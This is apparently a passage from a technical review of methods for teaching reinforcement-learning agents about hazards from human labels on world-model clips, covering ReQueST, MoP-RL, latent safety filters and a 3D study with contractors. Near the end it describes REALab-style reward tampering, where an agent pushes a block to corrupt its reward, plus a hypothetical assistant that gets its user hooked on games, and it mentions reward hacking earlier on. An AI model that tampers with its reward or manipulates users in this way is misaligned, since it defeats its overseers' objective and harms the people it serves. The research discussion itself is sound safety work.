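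### Which functions mattered

To measure how much each acquisition function contributed, Reddy and colleagues retrained with one removed at a time. The importance of each function depended on the domain and on how many labels the user had already given. In the racing game, removing the lowest-reward clips hurt performance most, perhaps because only they reliably showed the car on the grass. The car stayed on the road in the highest-reward clip, stopped at the road's edge in the disagreement clip and did not move in the novelty clip. Without the lowest-reward clips, the reward model would have had few examples of the hazard that the agent was supposed to avoid.

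Given this result, a designer using the method on a new task would not know in advance which function to drop to save the user's time. Running all four is the cautious choice, although the model will then learn very little from some of the clips.

Reddy and colleagues also compared their optimised clips with clips sampled at random from the same environment model, and the optimised clips were better training material overall. Random clips tend to miss rare events. Only about ten of Rahtz and colleagues' 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so a reward model that had to learn the task from that event alone had very few examples to learn from. An equally rare hazard would be just as hard to learn about from random clips.

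ReQueST's synthesised queries did better than earlier methods, which ask the user about real trajectories, only when training and test differed. There was no gain when the test runs began in the same places as the training runs. In that case, real trajectories already cover the situations the agent will face, although collecting them can still mean running into hazards.

### Taking queries from the planner

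ReQueST runs a separate search for each query and starts planning for the real task only when the reward model is finished. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, noticed that a planner already generates many imagined trajectories, and that a user could judge some of them. In their method, MoP-RL ("model-based preference-based reinforcement learning"), the user chooses which of two imagined trajectories they prefer. The researchers argue that this is less work for the user than labelling every step, as ReQueST requires.

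The planner uses the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of random action sequences, predicts the result of each with the learned dynamics model and scores it with the current reward model. It keeps the best few, called the elites, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them. After several rounds, the sequences converge on those the reward model scores highest.

If every query came from the last round, the user would have to compare nearly identical trajectories. MoP-RL therefore picks one random moment in each episode and saves trajectories from all the planning rounds at that moment. It takes elites from the last round and poorer sequences from the earlier ones. From this pool, it selects the pairs with the highest information gain:

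information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each network's prediction)

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. The score is high when each network is confident of the user's answer but the ensemble as a whole is uncertain. This is the same quantity as ReQueST's disagreement score for a single step, applied to the question "which do you prefer?" instead of "is this step unsafe?". If one network gives the first trajectory a 0.9 chance of being preferred and another gives it 0.1, the score is again 0.37 nats.

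Liu and colleagues describe their query generation as safe because it requires no steps in the environment. That is true of the imagined trajectories, but MoP-RL acts in the environment at several other points:

- Before it learns any rewards, the agent explores to collect data for the dynamics model. In the simplest maze it moved at random, and in the other tasks it earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.
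- While the reward model is still learning, the agent carries out the first action of every plan, then plans again from wherever it has ended up.
- Each query starts from a state that the agent really reached during these episodes.

Unlike ReQueST, MoP-RL can expose the agent to hazards while it learns the reward. The planner selects the agent's real actions using a half-trained reward model and adds a bonus for unfamiliar states, which could lead the toy car towards the cliff. The user may object to an imagined fall, but the agent does not have to wait for that objection before it moves.

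The main comparison was with PEBBLE, a method that learns from preferences without a dynamics model. MoP-RL needed far fewer episodes while learning the reward, but the comparison changes when the earlier exploration is counted. The table gives the number of environment episodes for each task, without human demonstrations.

| Task | Method | Exploration | Reward learning | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
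| Maze, position given as coordinates | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 1,030 | 100% success |
| | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 350 | 100% success |
| Maze, seen as an image | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 | 25% success |
| | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 8,300 | 0% success |
| Robot arm scratching an itch | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | 2,508 | average reward −26.9 |
| | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 250 | average reward −46.1 |

In the simple maze, MoP-RL used about three times as many episodes as PEBBLE for the same result. Liu and colleagues, like Reddy and colleagues, defend this by arguing that one dynamics model can serve many users. Each new user requires 30 episodes instead of 200, so by these figures MoP-RL would need fewer episodes in total than PEBBLE from the sixth user onwards. With two human demonstrations, MoP-RL needed even fewer, solving the simple maze after 18 episodes of reward learning. It used the dynamics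 model to simulate increasingly clumsy versions of the demonstrations and ranked the clumsier ones lower, which added no real episodes.

A program supplied all the preferences. It made no mistakes, but it skipped any pair whose true rewards were too close, to imitate the difficulty a person would have comparing them. None of the tasks tested how well the agent avoided a hazard. Liu and colleagues list safety-critical tasks and a study with real users as future work.

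## From labels to a hazard detector, and from the detector to safe action

Before an agent can plan with the user's three labels (good, unsafe and neutral), the reward model has to use them to assign a number to any transition, including the many that the user never saw.

### From three labels to one number

The reward model in ReQueST is a classifier. It averages the label probabilities from the networks in the ensemble, of which Reddy and colleagues used four. If the networks put the chance that a transition is unsafe at 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.3. The predicted reward is

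r̂(s, a, s′) = p(good) × R_good + p(unsafe) × R_unsafe + p(neutral) × R_neutral

where p is the average probability and the three values of R are constants. The designer chooses the constants in advance, with R_unsafe no higher than R_neutral and R_neutral no higher than R_good.

The user's labels affect only the probabilities. A user can say that a transition is unsafe but not how bad it is, so a scratched bumper and a fall from a cliff would carry the same penalty. Reddy and colleagues used three labels because they are easy to give and kept the experiments simple. They note that a network could also predict the reward directly. Rahtz and colleagues later collected graded scores from people.

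Averaging also hides disagreement between the networks. Four networks that all gave a probability of 0.3 would produce the same reward as the four above. ReQueST uses disagreement to choose clips for the user, but not when the agent plans.

### Detecting a hazard and avoiding it

Reddy and colleagues used different constants in their two hazard tests. In the navigation task, where a dot has to avoid a trap, the rewards for good, unsafe and neutral were 1, −10 and 0. In the racing game they were 10, −1 and 0. Suppose the classifier gives a transition probabilities of 0.1 for good, 0.3 for unsafe and 0.6 for neutral:

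- Navigation: 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) + 0.6 × 0 = −2.9
- Racing: 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.6 × 0 = +0.7

The planner can seek a transition in the racing task but avoid one with the same prediction in the navigation task, because the two tasks use different constants to score predictions. In racing, the score turns negative only when "unsafe" is more than ten times as likely as "good". In navigation, it turns negative once "unsafe" is more than a tenth as likely as "good". Reddy and colleagues chose the racing constants to stop the car from driving too timidly and the navigation constants to keep the dot out of the trap.

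The detection rate therefore does not measure how often an agent avoids hazards. In the example, the most likely label is "neutral". If the state is unsafe, this counts as a missed hazard, yet the navigation agent would still steer away from it. Conversely, a racing agent with a perfect detector might still cut a corner over the grass, because it loses 5 points for five steps on the grass but gains 10 for reaching a new patch of road.

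A much larger penalty would prevent such trade-offs, but it would also magnify the effect of false alarms. At a penalty of −1,000, a 0.1% probability of "unsafe" would cancel the reward for a good step in the navigation task, so the agent might avoid a harmless route.

*SafeDojo* addresses this problem with an adjustable penalty. It argues that with a fixed penalty, the balance depends on a hand-chosen weight, and a trajectory with a high enough reward can still be chosen even if it exceeds the acceptable risk. The designer still has to choose the risk limit, but a limit on the predicted probability of a collision is easier to interpret than a penalty in points.

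### What a person can label

Human labellers had trouble with synthesised queries long before ReQueST. In 1992, Lang and Baum tried to train a network to recognise handwritten digits by having the program generate images for people to label. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) recount in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that the program typically produced a blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people labelled such images very inconsistently. These researchers add that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where the boundary of a concept lies, so sharper images would solve only part of the problem.

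ReQueST's disagreement queries tend to fall near such boundaries. In the navigation task, they clustered around the edges of the trap and the goal. Reddy and colleagues' test with synthesised digits resembled Lang and Baum's, but a program labelled the images. It could assign a digit to any image, however blurred, so the test could not show whether people would have struggled to label them.

*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) reports that many of Lang and Baum's images contained no recognisable symbol. Researchers responded with methods that choose queries from real examples, which at least make sense to a viewer. To cover hazards, these methods would need real recordings of them, which synthesised queries are meant to make unnecessary.

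Angluin and colleagues proposed letting the labeller answer "I don't know". In one version of their theory, the finished classifier may label those examples either way, because a person could not have said which label was right. That is reasonable for an image that blurs two digits together, but a blurred driving clip may hide a real cliff, so a cautious designer would treat "I don't know" as unsafe or ask again with a clearer clip. ReQueST doesn't offer this answer, so a puzzled user would probably choose "neutral", which would not steer the planner away from that state.

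*Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* analyses labellers who abstain from difficult questions until they have seen enough to decide. It proves that a program can still learn from them, but learning takes longer, by an amount that depends on when they make up their minds. Asking people for fewer judgements also makes labelling easier. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the person only has to end a run when it becomes unsafe. That is one decision per run, compared with a label for each of the 50 steps in a racing clip, although a slow reaction would put the boundary between safe and unsafe in the wrong place.

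Some hazards have no visible sign. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. A safety program was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. The program lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when its world model had learned from both an infrared and a colour camera, but failed in 17 of 20 when the model had learned from the colour camera alone.

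The colour images contained too little information about temperature. The labels were not the problem, because they came automatically from the infrared images. A classifier that used the colour images was right 87% of the time, but most moments were safe. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe moments equal weight, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A person labelling imagined colour clips would lack the same information and would have no infrared camera to correct the labels.

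In a second test, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A colour image can show spilled rice but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake only once. A user would readily label a spill as unsafe, but an imagined clip might show nothing coming out when the robot tilts the bottle.

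Kim and colleagues could reduce the temperature problem by using infrared images in training, even if the robot later had only a colour camera. For spills, they adjusted how readily the controller intervened, based on how well the model predicted failures. Both changes made the robot safer but more cautious.

Long-term harm is also difficult to label, because even a sharp clip of a doctor prescribing a drug may not show an effect that appears years later. Reddy and colleagues suggest combining ReQueST with methods that help people evaluate complex behaviour. One is recursive reward modelling, in which users first train simpler agents to assist them, for example by predicting a drug's side effects. The other is iterated amplification, which breaks a hard judgement into easier ones that a person and AI assistants can answer together. ReQueST's experiments did not include either method. Both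 could help a user reason about the available information, but they would not reveal a side effect that was absent from all the data.

### When the user stops

ReQueST has no fixed number of queries. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a user can stop labelling when the highest-reward clips look good, the lowest-reward clips look bad, and the clips the networks disagree about are also hard for the user to judge. If the networks disagree about a clip that the user finds easy, the reward model can still learn from more labels.

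In the navigation task, the early demonstrations started in the lower left of the map and reached the goal by going up and to the right. The reward model wrongly extrapolated that going farther in that direction would be even better, so its first highest-reward queries were clips in the upper right corner, beyond the goal. After the simulated user labelled these clips neutral, later highest-reward queries were at the goal itself.

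But a user's satisfaction with these clips is weak evidence that the model is right about other situations. If a user labelled 300 situations drawn at random from those the agent would meet, and agreed with the model every time, they could be 95% confident that it was wrong about fewer than 1% of such situations. That calculation doesn't apply to ReQueST's clips, because a search selects them for extreme scores and so tends to miss hazards like the potholes that every network mistakes for tarmac.

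The search can also miss mistakes it is meant to find, because it stops when no small change raises the score. For example, it may settle on a correctly rewarded bend in the road and miss a wrongly rewarded cliff that scores higher. Adding randomly generated clips would give the user a fairer sample of the reward model's predictions, but these clips would still come from the environment model and share its omissions.

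### Planning with the two models

The name for the agent's cycle of planning, acting briefly and planning again is model predictive control. Kazantzidis and colleagues set out the version they used in the racing game:

1. Compress the current camera image and combine it with the memory of earlier steps.
2. Generate a set of random but sensible action sequences, each as long as the planning horizon.
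3. Use the environment model to predict what would follow from each sequence.
4. Score every predicted step with the reward model and add up the scores for each sequence.
5. Choose the sequence with the highest total and carry out its first few actions.
6. Observe the real result and return to step 1.

Suppose the toy car is on square 4 and plans three moves ahead, with both models correct. Of the eight possible sequences, only "back, back, back" reaches the bay, and it scores +1. The two that begin "forward, forward" go over the cliff and score −10, and the other five score 0. The car moves back one square and plans again.

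From square 5, the same planner would stay away from the cliff, but nothing would steer it towards the bay, which is four moves away. A hazard beyond the horizon has no influence on the plan either. If a fast car needs 60 steps to stop and the planner looks only 50 steps ahead, it may detect the cliff too late to stop, even with perfect models. Reddy and colleagues used horizons of 50 steps in the racing game and 500 in the navigation task. Unlike the planner here, theirs adjusted the actions gradually, as in the search for queries, instead of choosing from a random set.

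Replanning limits the damage from prediction errors because each new plan starts from the car's actual state. If the car ends up slightly to the left of its predicted position, the next plan can correct for that, although replanning cannot undo a fall.

Another weakness of Reddy and colleagues' planner is that it uses the average predicted state. On ice, the toy car driving forward from square 4 might stop on square 5 nine times out of ten and slide to square 6 otherwise. The average position is 5.1, which the reward model would probably treat much like square 5, so the planner would calculate an expected reward close to 0. The correct expected reward is −1, because the car has a one in ten chance of losing 10 points.

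The method has no rule for stopping or asking for help, so the planner carries out the highest-scoring sequence even if every candidate leads to a hazard.

### How errors combine

To reject a dangerous plan, the agent needs an environment model that depicts the danger and a reward model that recognises it. If the environment model depicts the danger for 90% of dangerous plans, and the reward model recognises 95% of the dangers depicted, together they catch 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of dangerous plans. The other 14.5% look safe.

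That failure rate is for a single dangerous plan, but a planner compares many. Suppose it considers 20 dangerous shortcuts, each of which would beat every safe route if its danger went unnoticed. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one shortcut is 1 − 0.855²⁰, or about 96%. The planner would then choose a dangerous shortcut. Similar shortcuts would tend to share errors, which would lower this figure, but a wider search would raise it. A detector that performs well on recorded states can therefore do much worse on the states that a planner selects.

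*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) traces the errors of a large world model, trained on 200 simulated control tasks, to different stages of prediction. The encoder and decoder could reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from the training data, so any later plan would be for the wrong maze. The dynamics model could ignore the action. Braking as a car approached a cliff would then produce the same clip as accelerating, and no reward model could tell the two apart. Over many steps, the model could also predict impossible events, such as the ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point. An equivalent error would put the toy car back on the road after its fall.

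These errors were most common where training data was scarce, and Hansen and Wang could predict them from signals such as the spread between repeated predictions. They used these signals to find trajectories the model was likely to get wrong, then ran them in the live environment to collect better data. As few as 50 trajectories were enough to adapt the model to a new environment. This method is efficient in a simulator, but it sends the agent to states where its model is most likely to be wrong, and some of those states may be hazardous.

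### Filters that also avoid the unfamiliar

The same kind of signal can mark places to avoid. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses it in a safety filter, which checks each action proposed by a person or another program and substitutes a safer one if necessary. The filter is "latent" because it works with the compressed states of a world model.

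It starts with a classifier ℓ, which gives a positive score to safe states and a negative score to failures. From this, reinforcement learning inside the world model estimates a safety value:

V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and the highest V(z′) that any action can reach

z is the current compressed state and z′ is the next one. V is the score of the worst moment on the safest available route, and a negative value means failure is unavoidable. If the toy car were rolling across square 5 too fast to stop, V would be negative even though the car was still on the road. Unlike the sum of rewards in ReQueST's planner, where progress can make up for a penalty, V depends only on the worst moment.

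A filter trained on known failures alone inherits the world model's mistakes. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car whose training recordings never show it entering a certain danger zone. When the model imagines the car driving in, the car jumps to a safe position, so the filter has nothing to object to. Their method, UNISafe, therefore trains an ensemble to predict the next compressed state and replaces ℓ with

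ℓ′ = the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ × (ε − u)

where u is the ensemble's disagreement, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. Once u exceeds ε, the score is negative and the filter treats the transition as a failure. The researchers set ε from recordings they had held back, so that most familiar transitions stay below it. This limits false alarms on familiar ground, but it does not fix the share of hazards that the filter catches.

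The failure labels have only two values and apply to recorded images in which a failure is visible. Nobody labels imagined situations, so most of the tests needed recordings of real or simulated failures. In the one exception, Seo and colleagues trained a filter on 1,000 safe drives that never entered the danger zone. It still recognised 95% of unsafe states, while wrongly rejecting 7% of safe ones. This worked because the area missing from the recordings was also the dangerous one. The filter would have rejected a harmless area too if it had been missing from the recordings.

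In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The training data was 3,000 recordings of safe and unsafe attempts. Each filter was tested from 1,000 starting positions.

| What the filter avoids | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
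| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Unfamiliar states, learned from successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar states (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one attempt in five still failed, and it overrode more than a third of the actions. Compared with using only the filter for unfamiliar states, it mostly replaced failures with unfinished attempts. The researchers also tested it on a real robot arm playing Jenga, using 720 recordings, including 90 failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter for known failures.

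Like ReQueST's disagreement score, UNISafe misses mistakes that all the networks share. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model of a simulated car on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone where the car went 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low because every network had learned the same normal speed, and UNISafe did not prevent the car from hitting an obstacle.

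Their alternative compares each prediction with the state inferred from the next camera image. It uses recent errors to set a margin around the next prediction, and judges safety by the worst state within that margin. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew, the margin widened and the filter steered away in time. But the car had to slip before the filter could measure the error. The filter starts with its widest margin while it has little data, which helps at first, but it cannot prevent an accident that is the first effect of a sudden later change.

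Compression can also make a filter fail. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a ball through a simulated maze containing a randomly placed block. They compared three ways of using safety labels and adjusted each filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions overall.

| Use of the safety labels | Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepted | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
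|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on an unchanged world model | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Add them to the world model's training | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Train a separate encoder | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The block was visible in the camera images, but the ordinary world model's compressed state did not preserve it. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the first filter never both refused the dangerous action and accepted the safe one. The filter with a separate encoder did so in 86% of pairs. With this filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did without one, and the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 48% to 7%.

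ReQueST's racing reward model resembles the first design, because it classifies compressed states from an encoder trained without the user's labels. That encoder learned to redraw the whole image, so it may preserve large objects better than the maze encoder does, but a small pothole could still disappear. The reward model might then be unable to learn to recognise potholes even if the user labelled every one correctly. The 2% miss rate in the maze applies only to the random actions in the recordings, and Mootz and colleagues leave planner-proposed actions to future work.

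## The first tests of hazard detection

Reddy and colleagues designed their navigation task so that the agent would never reach the hazard in ordinary training. The map is a square with sides of length 1. It has a small circular goal in the lower left and a small circular trap in the upper right. In training, the agent starts in the lower left corner, close to the goal. In the test, it starts in the upper right corner and has to get around the trap to reach the goal.

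The state is the agent's two-dimensional position, and an action is a velocity. The agent can move at most 0.01 per step and has 1,000 steps. Moving in a straight line between opposite corners takes 142 steps, and the planner plans 500 steps ahead, so the trap is always within its horizon.

A program simulated the user, labelling each move "good" if it ended inside the goal, "unsafe" if it ended inside the trap and "neutral" if it ended anywhere else. The reward model started with a few labelled demonstrations from the training corner, where most positions were neutral and a few were good, so nothing in the demonstrations indicated that the map had a trap.

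### Results in the navigation task

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that could request labels only for positions an agent had reached in the training environment. In one, the agent planned to maximise the reward predicted by the current reward model, and in the other, it moved at random. They ran each method with three random seeds, which set the networks' starting weights and other random choices.

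With ReQueST, the finished reward model classified every unsafe state in the evaluation data as unsafe, and the agent did not crash in the test. Neither baseline learned about the trap, and their agents never reached the goal. In DeepMind's published charts, the baselines' crash rates stayed between about 70% and 90%. ReQueST's crash rate started at about 90% but fell towards zero as the labels accumulated. Since the planner and the dynamics stayed the same, the difference must have come from the labels.

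In the same charts, ReQueST's success rate is roughly 60% to 80%. In the remaining runs, the agent neither crashed nor reached the goal in time. An agent can avoid every crash by never moving, so the success rate is needed to show that ReQueST's agent was also doing the task.

The baselines' failure follows almost directly from the layout. Even 1,000 random steps of maximum length would typically take an agent only about 0.3 from its starting corner, and the trap is on the far side of the map. The planning baseline found the goal immediately and then stopped exploring, because it was already earning the maximum of 1 point per step there.

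### How the queries moved

ReQueST's first queries were spread fairly evenly over the map, except for the high-reward queries. These went to the upper right corner, because of the reward model's early mistake about it, until the user labelled the corner neutral.

That correction mattered because the test also starts in the upper right corner, and an agent that still expected a high reward there would have had little reason to leave. The mistake may have helped ReQueST find the trap, since it drew queries to the part of the map where the trap was. In a different layout, the mistake could have drawn queries away from the trap.

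Once the user had labelled some positions inside the trap, the low-reward queries clustered there, while the disagreement queries were concentrated at the edges of the trap and the goal. The novelty queries were in the corners of the map. Reddy and colleagues point out that labels from the corners were useful because they helped the reward model learn that the trap and the goal were small and did not extend that far.

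Reddy and colleagues used the same task to test whether ReQueST could correct reward hacking. They counted how often the reward model classified a neutral or unsafe state as good. ReQueST reduced this error rate, while the baselines' reward models continued to predict a high reward beyond the goal.

### What a perfect detection rate leaves out

The detection rate counts only truly unsafe states, so a reward model could score 100% by classifying the whole map as unsafe. The reward-hacking measure would not reveal these false alarms, because it counts only states wrongly classified as good.

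Accuracy does, because it counts every kind of mistake. For this measure, Reddy and colleagues drew positions evenly from the whole map. Suppose the trap and the goal each cover 5% of it. Three imaginary reward models would then score as follows:

| Reward model | Detection rate | Neutral or unsafe states called good | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything unsafe | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Calls everything neutral | 0% | 0% | 90% |
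| Correct, but draws the trap at twice its true area | 100% | 0% | 95% |

All the accuracies that Reddy and colleagues plotted for this task were above 70%, which rules out a model that classifies everything as unsafe. But high accuracy alone would be weak evidence of safety, so the two measures have to be read together. Most of the map is neutral, and a model that had learned nothing about the trap could still score 90%.

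Even together, detection rate and accuracy barely reflect a moderate number of false alarms. The third model has a perfect detection rate and 95% accuracy, although half of its alarms are false. On an open map, these false alarms only make the agent take a short detour. If the trap lay beside a narrow passage to the goal, the same error could make the agent avoid the passage and get stuck.

The detection rate came from a separate dataset of 100 expert and 100 random trajectories, with a balanced mix of good, unsafe and neutral transitions. The dataset has plenty of unsafe states to test, but they all belong to one trap. Results from three seeds show how much detection varies between training runs on this map, but not how it would change on a map with several traps, or with one too small for the early queries to hit.

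### What the navigation result rests on

Each query in the navigation task was a single move from the starting corner to a position that ReQueST chose. Reddy and colleagues set λ to 0, which removed any penalty for implausible moves, so the position could be anywhere on the map. A jump from the corner to the centre covers a distance of 0.71, about 70 times as far as the agent can move in one step. The simulated user labelled each move only by where it ended, so impossible jumps were as easy to label as possible ones, and ReQueST could get a label for any position on the map.

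With λ = ∞, the query must obey the dynamics, so a one-step query can reach only points about 0.01 from the corner, all of them neutral. Reddy and colleagues tried both settings and describe the comparison as a sanity check. They expected λ = 0 to do best and λ = ∞ to fail, and a low value did turn out to be critical.

The environment model only predicted the agent's movements during planning and played no part in finding the trap. It had little room for error because the researchers had written the movement rule themselves: the next position is the current position plus the velocity, with a little random noise. The experiment shows that a user's labels are enough to teach an agent about a hazard it has never met, provided that something can depict the hazard, but it does not show that a simulator learned from recordings will do so.

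Part of ReQueST's advantage seems to have come from being able to ask about any position. Reddy and colleagues also trained reward models on positions drawn at random from the whole map, with no acquisition function. ReQueST learned faster, but the random queries also worked. This isn't surprising in two dimensions, where 100 labels in an even grid would put every point on the map within about 0.07 of a labelled one. No such grid could cover the possible images in a driving game, so the choice of queries matters far more there.

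### Car Racing

The second test used a car-racing video game in which the hazard is grass. The game's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, describes it as the easiest control task to learn from pixels. The player sees the car from above and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. Every episode has a new random track. The simulated user labelled a move "good" if the car reached a new patch of road, "neutral" if it was on a patch it had already visited and "unsafe" if it was off the road.

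This time the environment model was learned, and every query had to be consistent with it. Reddy and colleagues followed the method of *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), whose own model was trained on 10,000 runs of random driving. Few hazards would be easier for a learned simulator to depict than driving onto grass. An agent that steers at random leaves the road, so its recordings show what happens on grass. Grass is also in view almost all the time. When Kazantzidis and colleagues prepared images from the same game, they cropped the left and right edges because these normally showed only grass.

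Random driving provides less information about driving well. *Evolutionary Planning in Latent Space* (2020) compared two simulators of this game, one trained on 10,000 random runs and the other on 5,000 random and 5,000 expert runs. An agent that planned with the first drove unsteadily and only sometimes managed sharp corners. The expert runs improved the second simulator's predictions, and the agent drove significantly better with it. The racing test therefore had many recordings of accidents and few of competent driving, the opposite of most real driving.

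According to DeepMind's chart, ReQueST's reward peaked at nearly 1,700, while the methods that used real trajectories as queries stayed below 1,000. ReQueST also outperformed the imperfect demonstrations used to initialise its reward model. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of its lead to the other methods' queries, which were too alike and rarely showed the car off the road, so those methods' reward models had trouble telling good, unsafe and neutral states apart.

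The reward is a poor measure of safety, though. With 10 points for each new patch and a loss of 1 point for each step on the grass, a car could score 1,700 by covering 170 patches without ever leaving the road. It could also do so by covering 200 patches and spending 300 steps on the grass:

200 × 10 − 300 × 1 = 1,700

An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the second car would spend at least 30% of its time in the state the user labelled unsafe. In the racing test, ReQueST learned the task better than the baselines, but this is much weaker evidence of hazard avoidance than the navigation result, which included a separate crash rate. Kazantzidis and colleagues later measured the share of steps on grass separately and found no clear difference between ReQueST and a version in which a person created the clips by driving inside the simulator.

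### The simulated racing user

In the navigation task, the program could read each label from the position. This was impossible in the racing game, because the game's scoring code works on the state of the game and cannot score an imagined picture. Kazantzidis and colleagues describe the earlier simulated user as another reward model, trained on many expert and random demonstrations from the real game. The simulated user had therefore learned to recognise grass from real recordings of a car driving on it. A person would not have needed those recordings, so this is a reasonable shortcut in an experiment, but it would not be available for a new hazard that nobody had recorded.

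The shortcut also makes labelling look easier than it is. The person who labelled imagined racing clips for Kazantzidis and colleagues could easily see grass, but not the boundaries between patches of road. They had to judge whether the car had reached a new patch from clues such as how hard it was accelerating and whether the next bend was getting closer. They could also skip a frame that the simulator had garbled, whereas a trained network would label it anyway.

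The simulated user could also label without tiring, unlike a person. Reddy and colleagues' main racing chart goes up to 25,000 labels, one for each step of a clip. The person in the later study averaged 1.66 seconds per label, so 25,000 labels would take about eleven and a half hours at that rate. All 25,000 may not be necessary, since that person's best ReQueST model needed only 3,675.

### When training and test conditions match

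Reddy and colleagues also repeated the navigation and digit tests without changing the conditions between training and testing. ReQueST then matched the baselines or did worse. In the navigation task, the agent started beside the goal in both training and testing. It would rarely come near the trap, so labels for positions inside the trap did not improve its performance.

Asking about remote possibilities uses up some of the user's labels, and a user with time for only a few would have to weigh this drawback. The drawback is to be expected in the matched test, which measured performance from the familiar corner, where knowing about the trap has almost no value. If the agent might ever start from another corner, the labels about the trap could prevent a crash.

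The racing game is an exception to this pattern. ReQueST beat both baselines even though the training and test conditions were the same, which Reddy and colleagues chose because they considered the task hard enough without a change. Grass borders the whole track, so a racing agent can drift onto it in any run, whereas an agent that starts next to the goal has no reason to cross the map to the trap. Real queries in the racing game seldom showed the car on the grass, so the baselines had few examples of a hazard the agent would face in the test. Synthesised queries can therefore help even when nothing changes between training and deployment, if the hazard is nearby but rare in the trajectories the user would otherwise label.

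## A 3D test with human contractors

Both original tests used a program in place of the user. Rahtz and colleagues were the first to try ReQueST with real people, and they replaced the racing game's top-down view with first-person video. They wanted to know whether a learned simulator could produce clips clear enough for people to judge, and whether the amount of human work the method needed would be practical.

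The experiment's picture quality is now outdated. Its simulator drew images of 96 by 72 pixels and could not reliably keep a scene coherent for a whole 15-second episode. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a simulator from the same laboratory that responds to a player in real time, with sound and more advanced physics. It can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026). The 2022 findings about people's labels, and about training without recordings of accidents, depend less on picture quality.

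### Apples, edges and blocks

The task is to eat apples by walking up to them. Two lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. An episode lasts up to 900 steps and ends early if the agent eats the apple behind the gate.

In the cliff-edge variant, the arena has no walls, and falling off counts as unsafe and ends the episode. The arena comes in three sizes, with the apples always the same distance from the agent's starting point. A larger arena is easier because it leaves more floor between the apples and the edge.

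The dangerous-blocks variant adapts an idea from *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a platform for studying tampering. An agent tampers when it interferes with whatever communicates its objective and then pursues the corrupted objective. For example, a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings might get the user hooked on games, because the user's preferences would then be easier to satisfy. Most simulators rule out tampering by sending the reward through a channel the agent cannot affect. In REALab, objects in the arena carry the reward, and the agent can push them around.

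Here the objects are two red blocks, and the reward is 0 when they are one metre apart. To send a reward of r, the program moves one of them, the offset block, r metres farther away. If the agent bumps into the offset block, the reward is wrong only until the next step, when the program puts the block back. If the agent bumps into the other one, the base block, the reward stays wrong, because the program keeps placing the offset block as if the base block had never moved.

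If the agent pushes the base block one metre away from its partner, it receives a reward of 1 on every step after that, the same as for eating an apple. With 500 steps left, that adds up to 500 points, while all three apples together are worth 3. Rahtz and colleagues therefore counted any contact with a block as unsafe.

### The human work

The contractors did three jobs:

| Job | Data | People | Person-hours |
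|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena | 15,000 trajectories, about 10 million frames | 20 | 160 |
| Scoring clips of random actions | 500 clips, about 20,000 scores | 1 | 8 |
| Scoring clips chosen for high or low predicted reward | 200 clips, about 5,000 scores | 1 | 2 |

Exploration took 94% of the time in this experiment. ReQueST searches for informative clips so that the user has fewer to label, but labelling already took far less time than exploration. Labelling would take a larger share if many tasks shared one environment model.

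The work was also dull, and some contractors spent whole recordings standing nearly still or walking in a straight line. The researchers counted the actions in each recording to check that these made up only a small part of the data. During one round of scoring, contractors reported mild motion sickness from the lagging interface.

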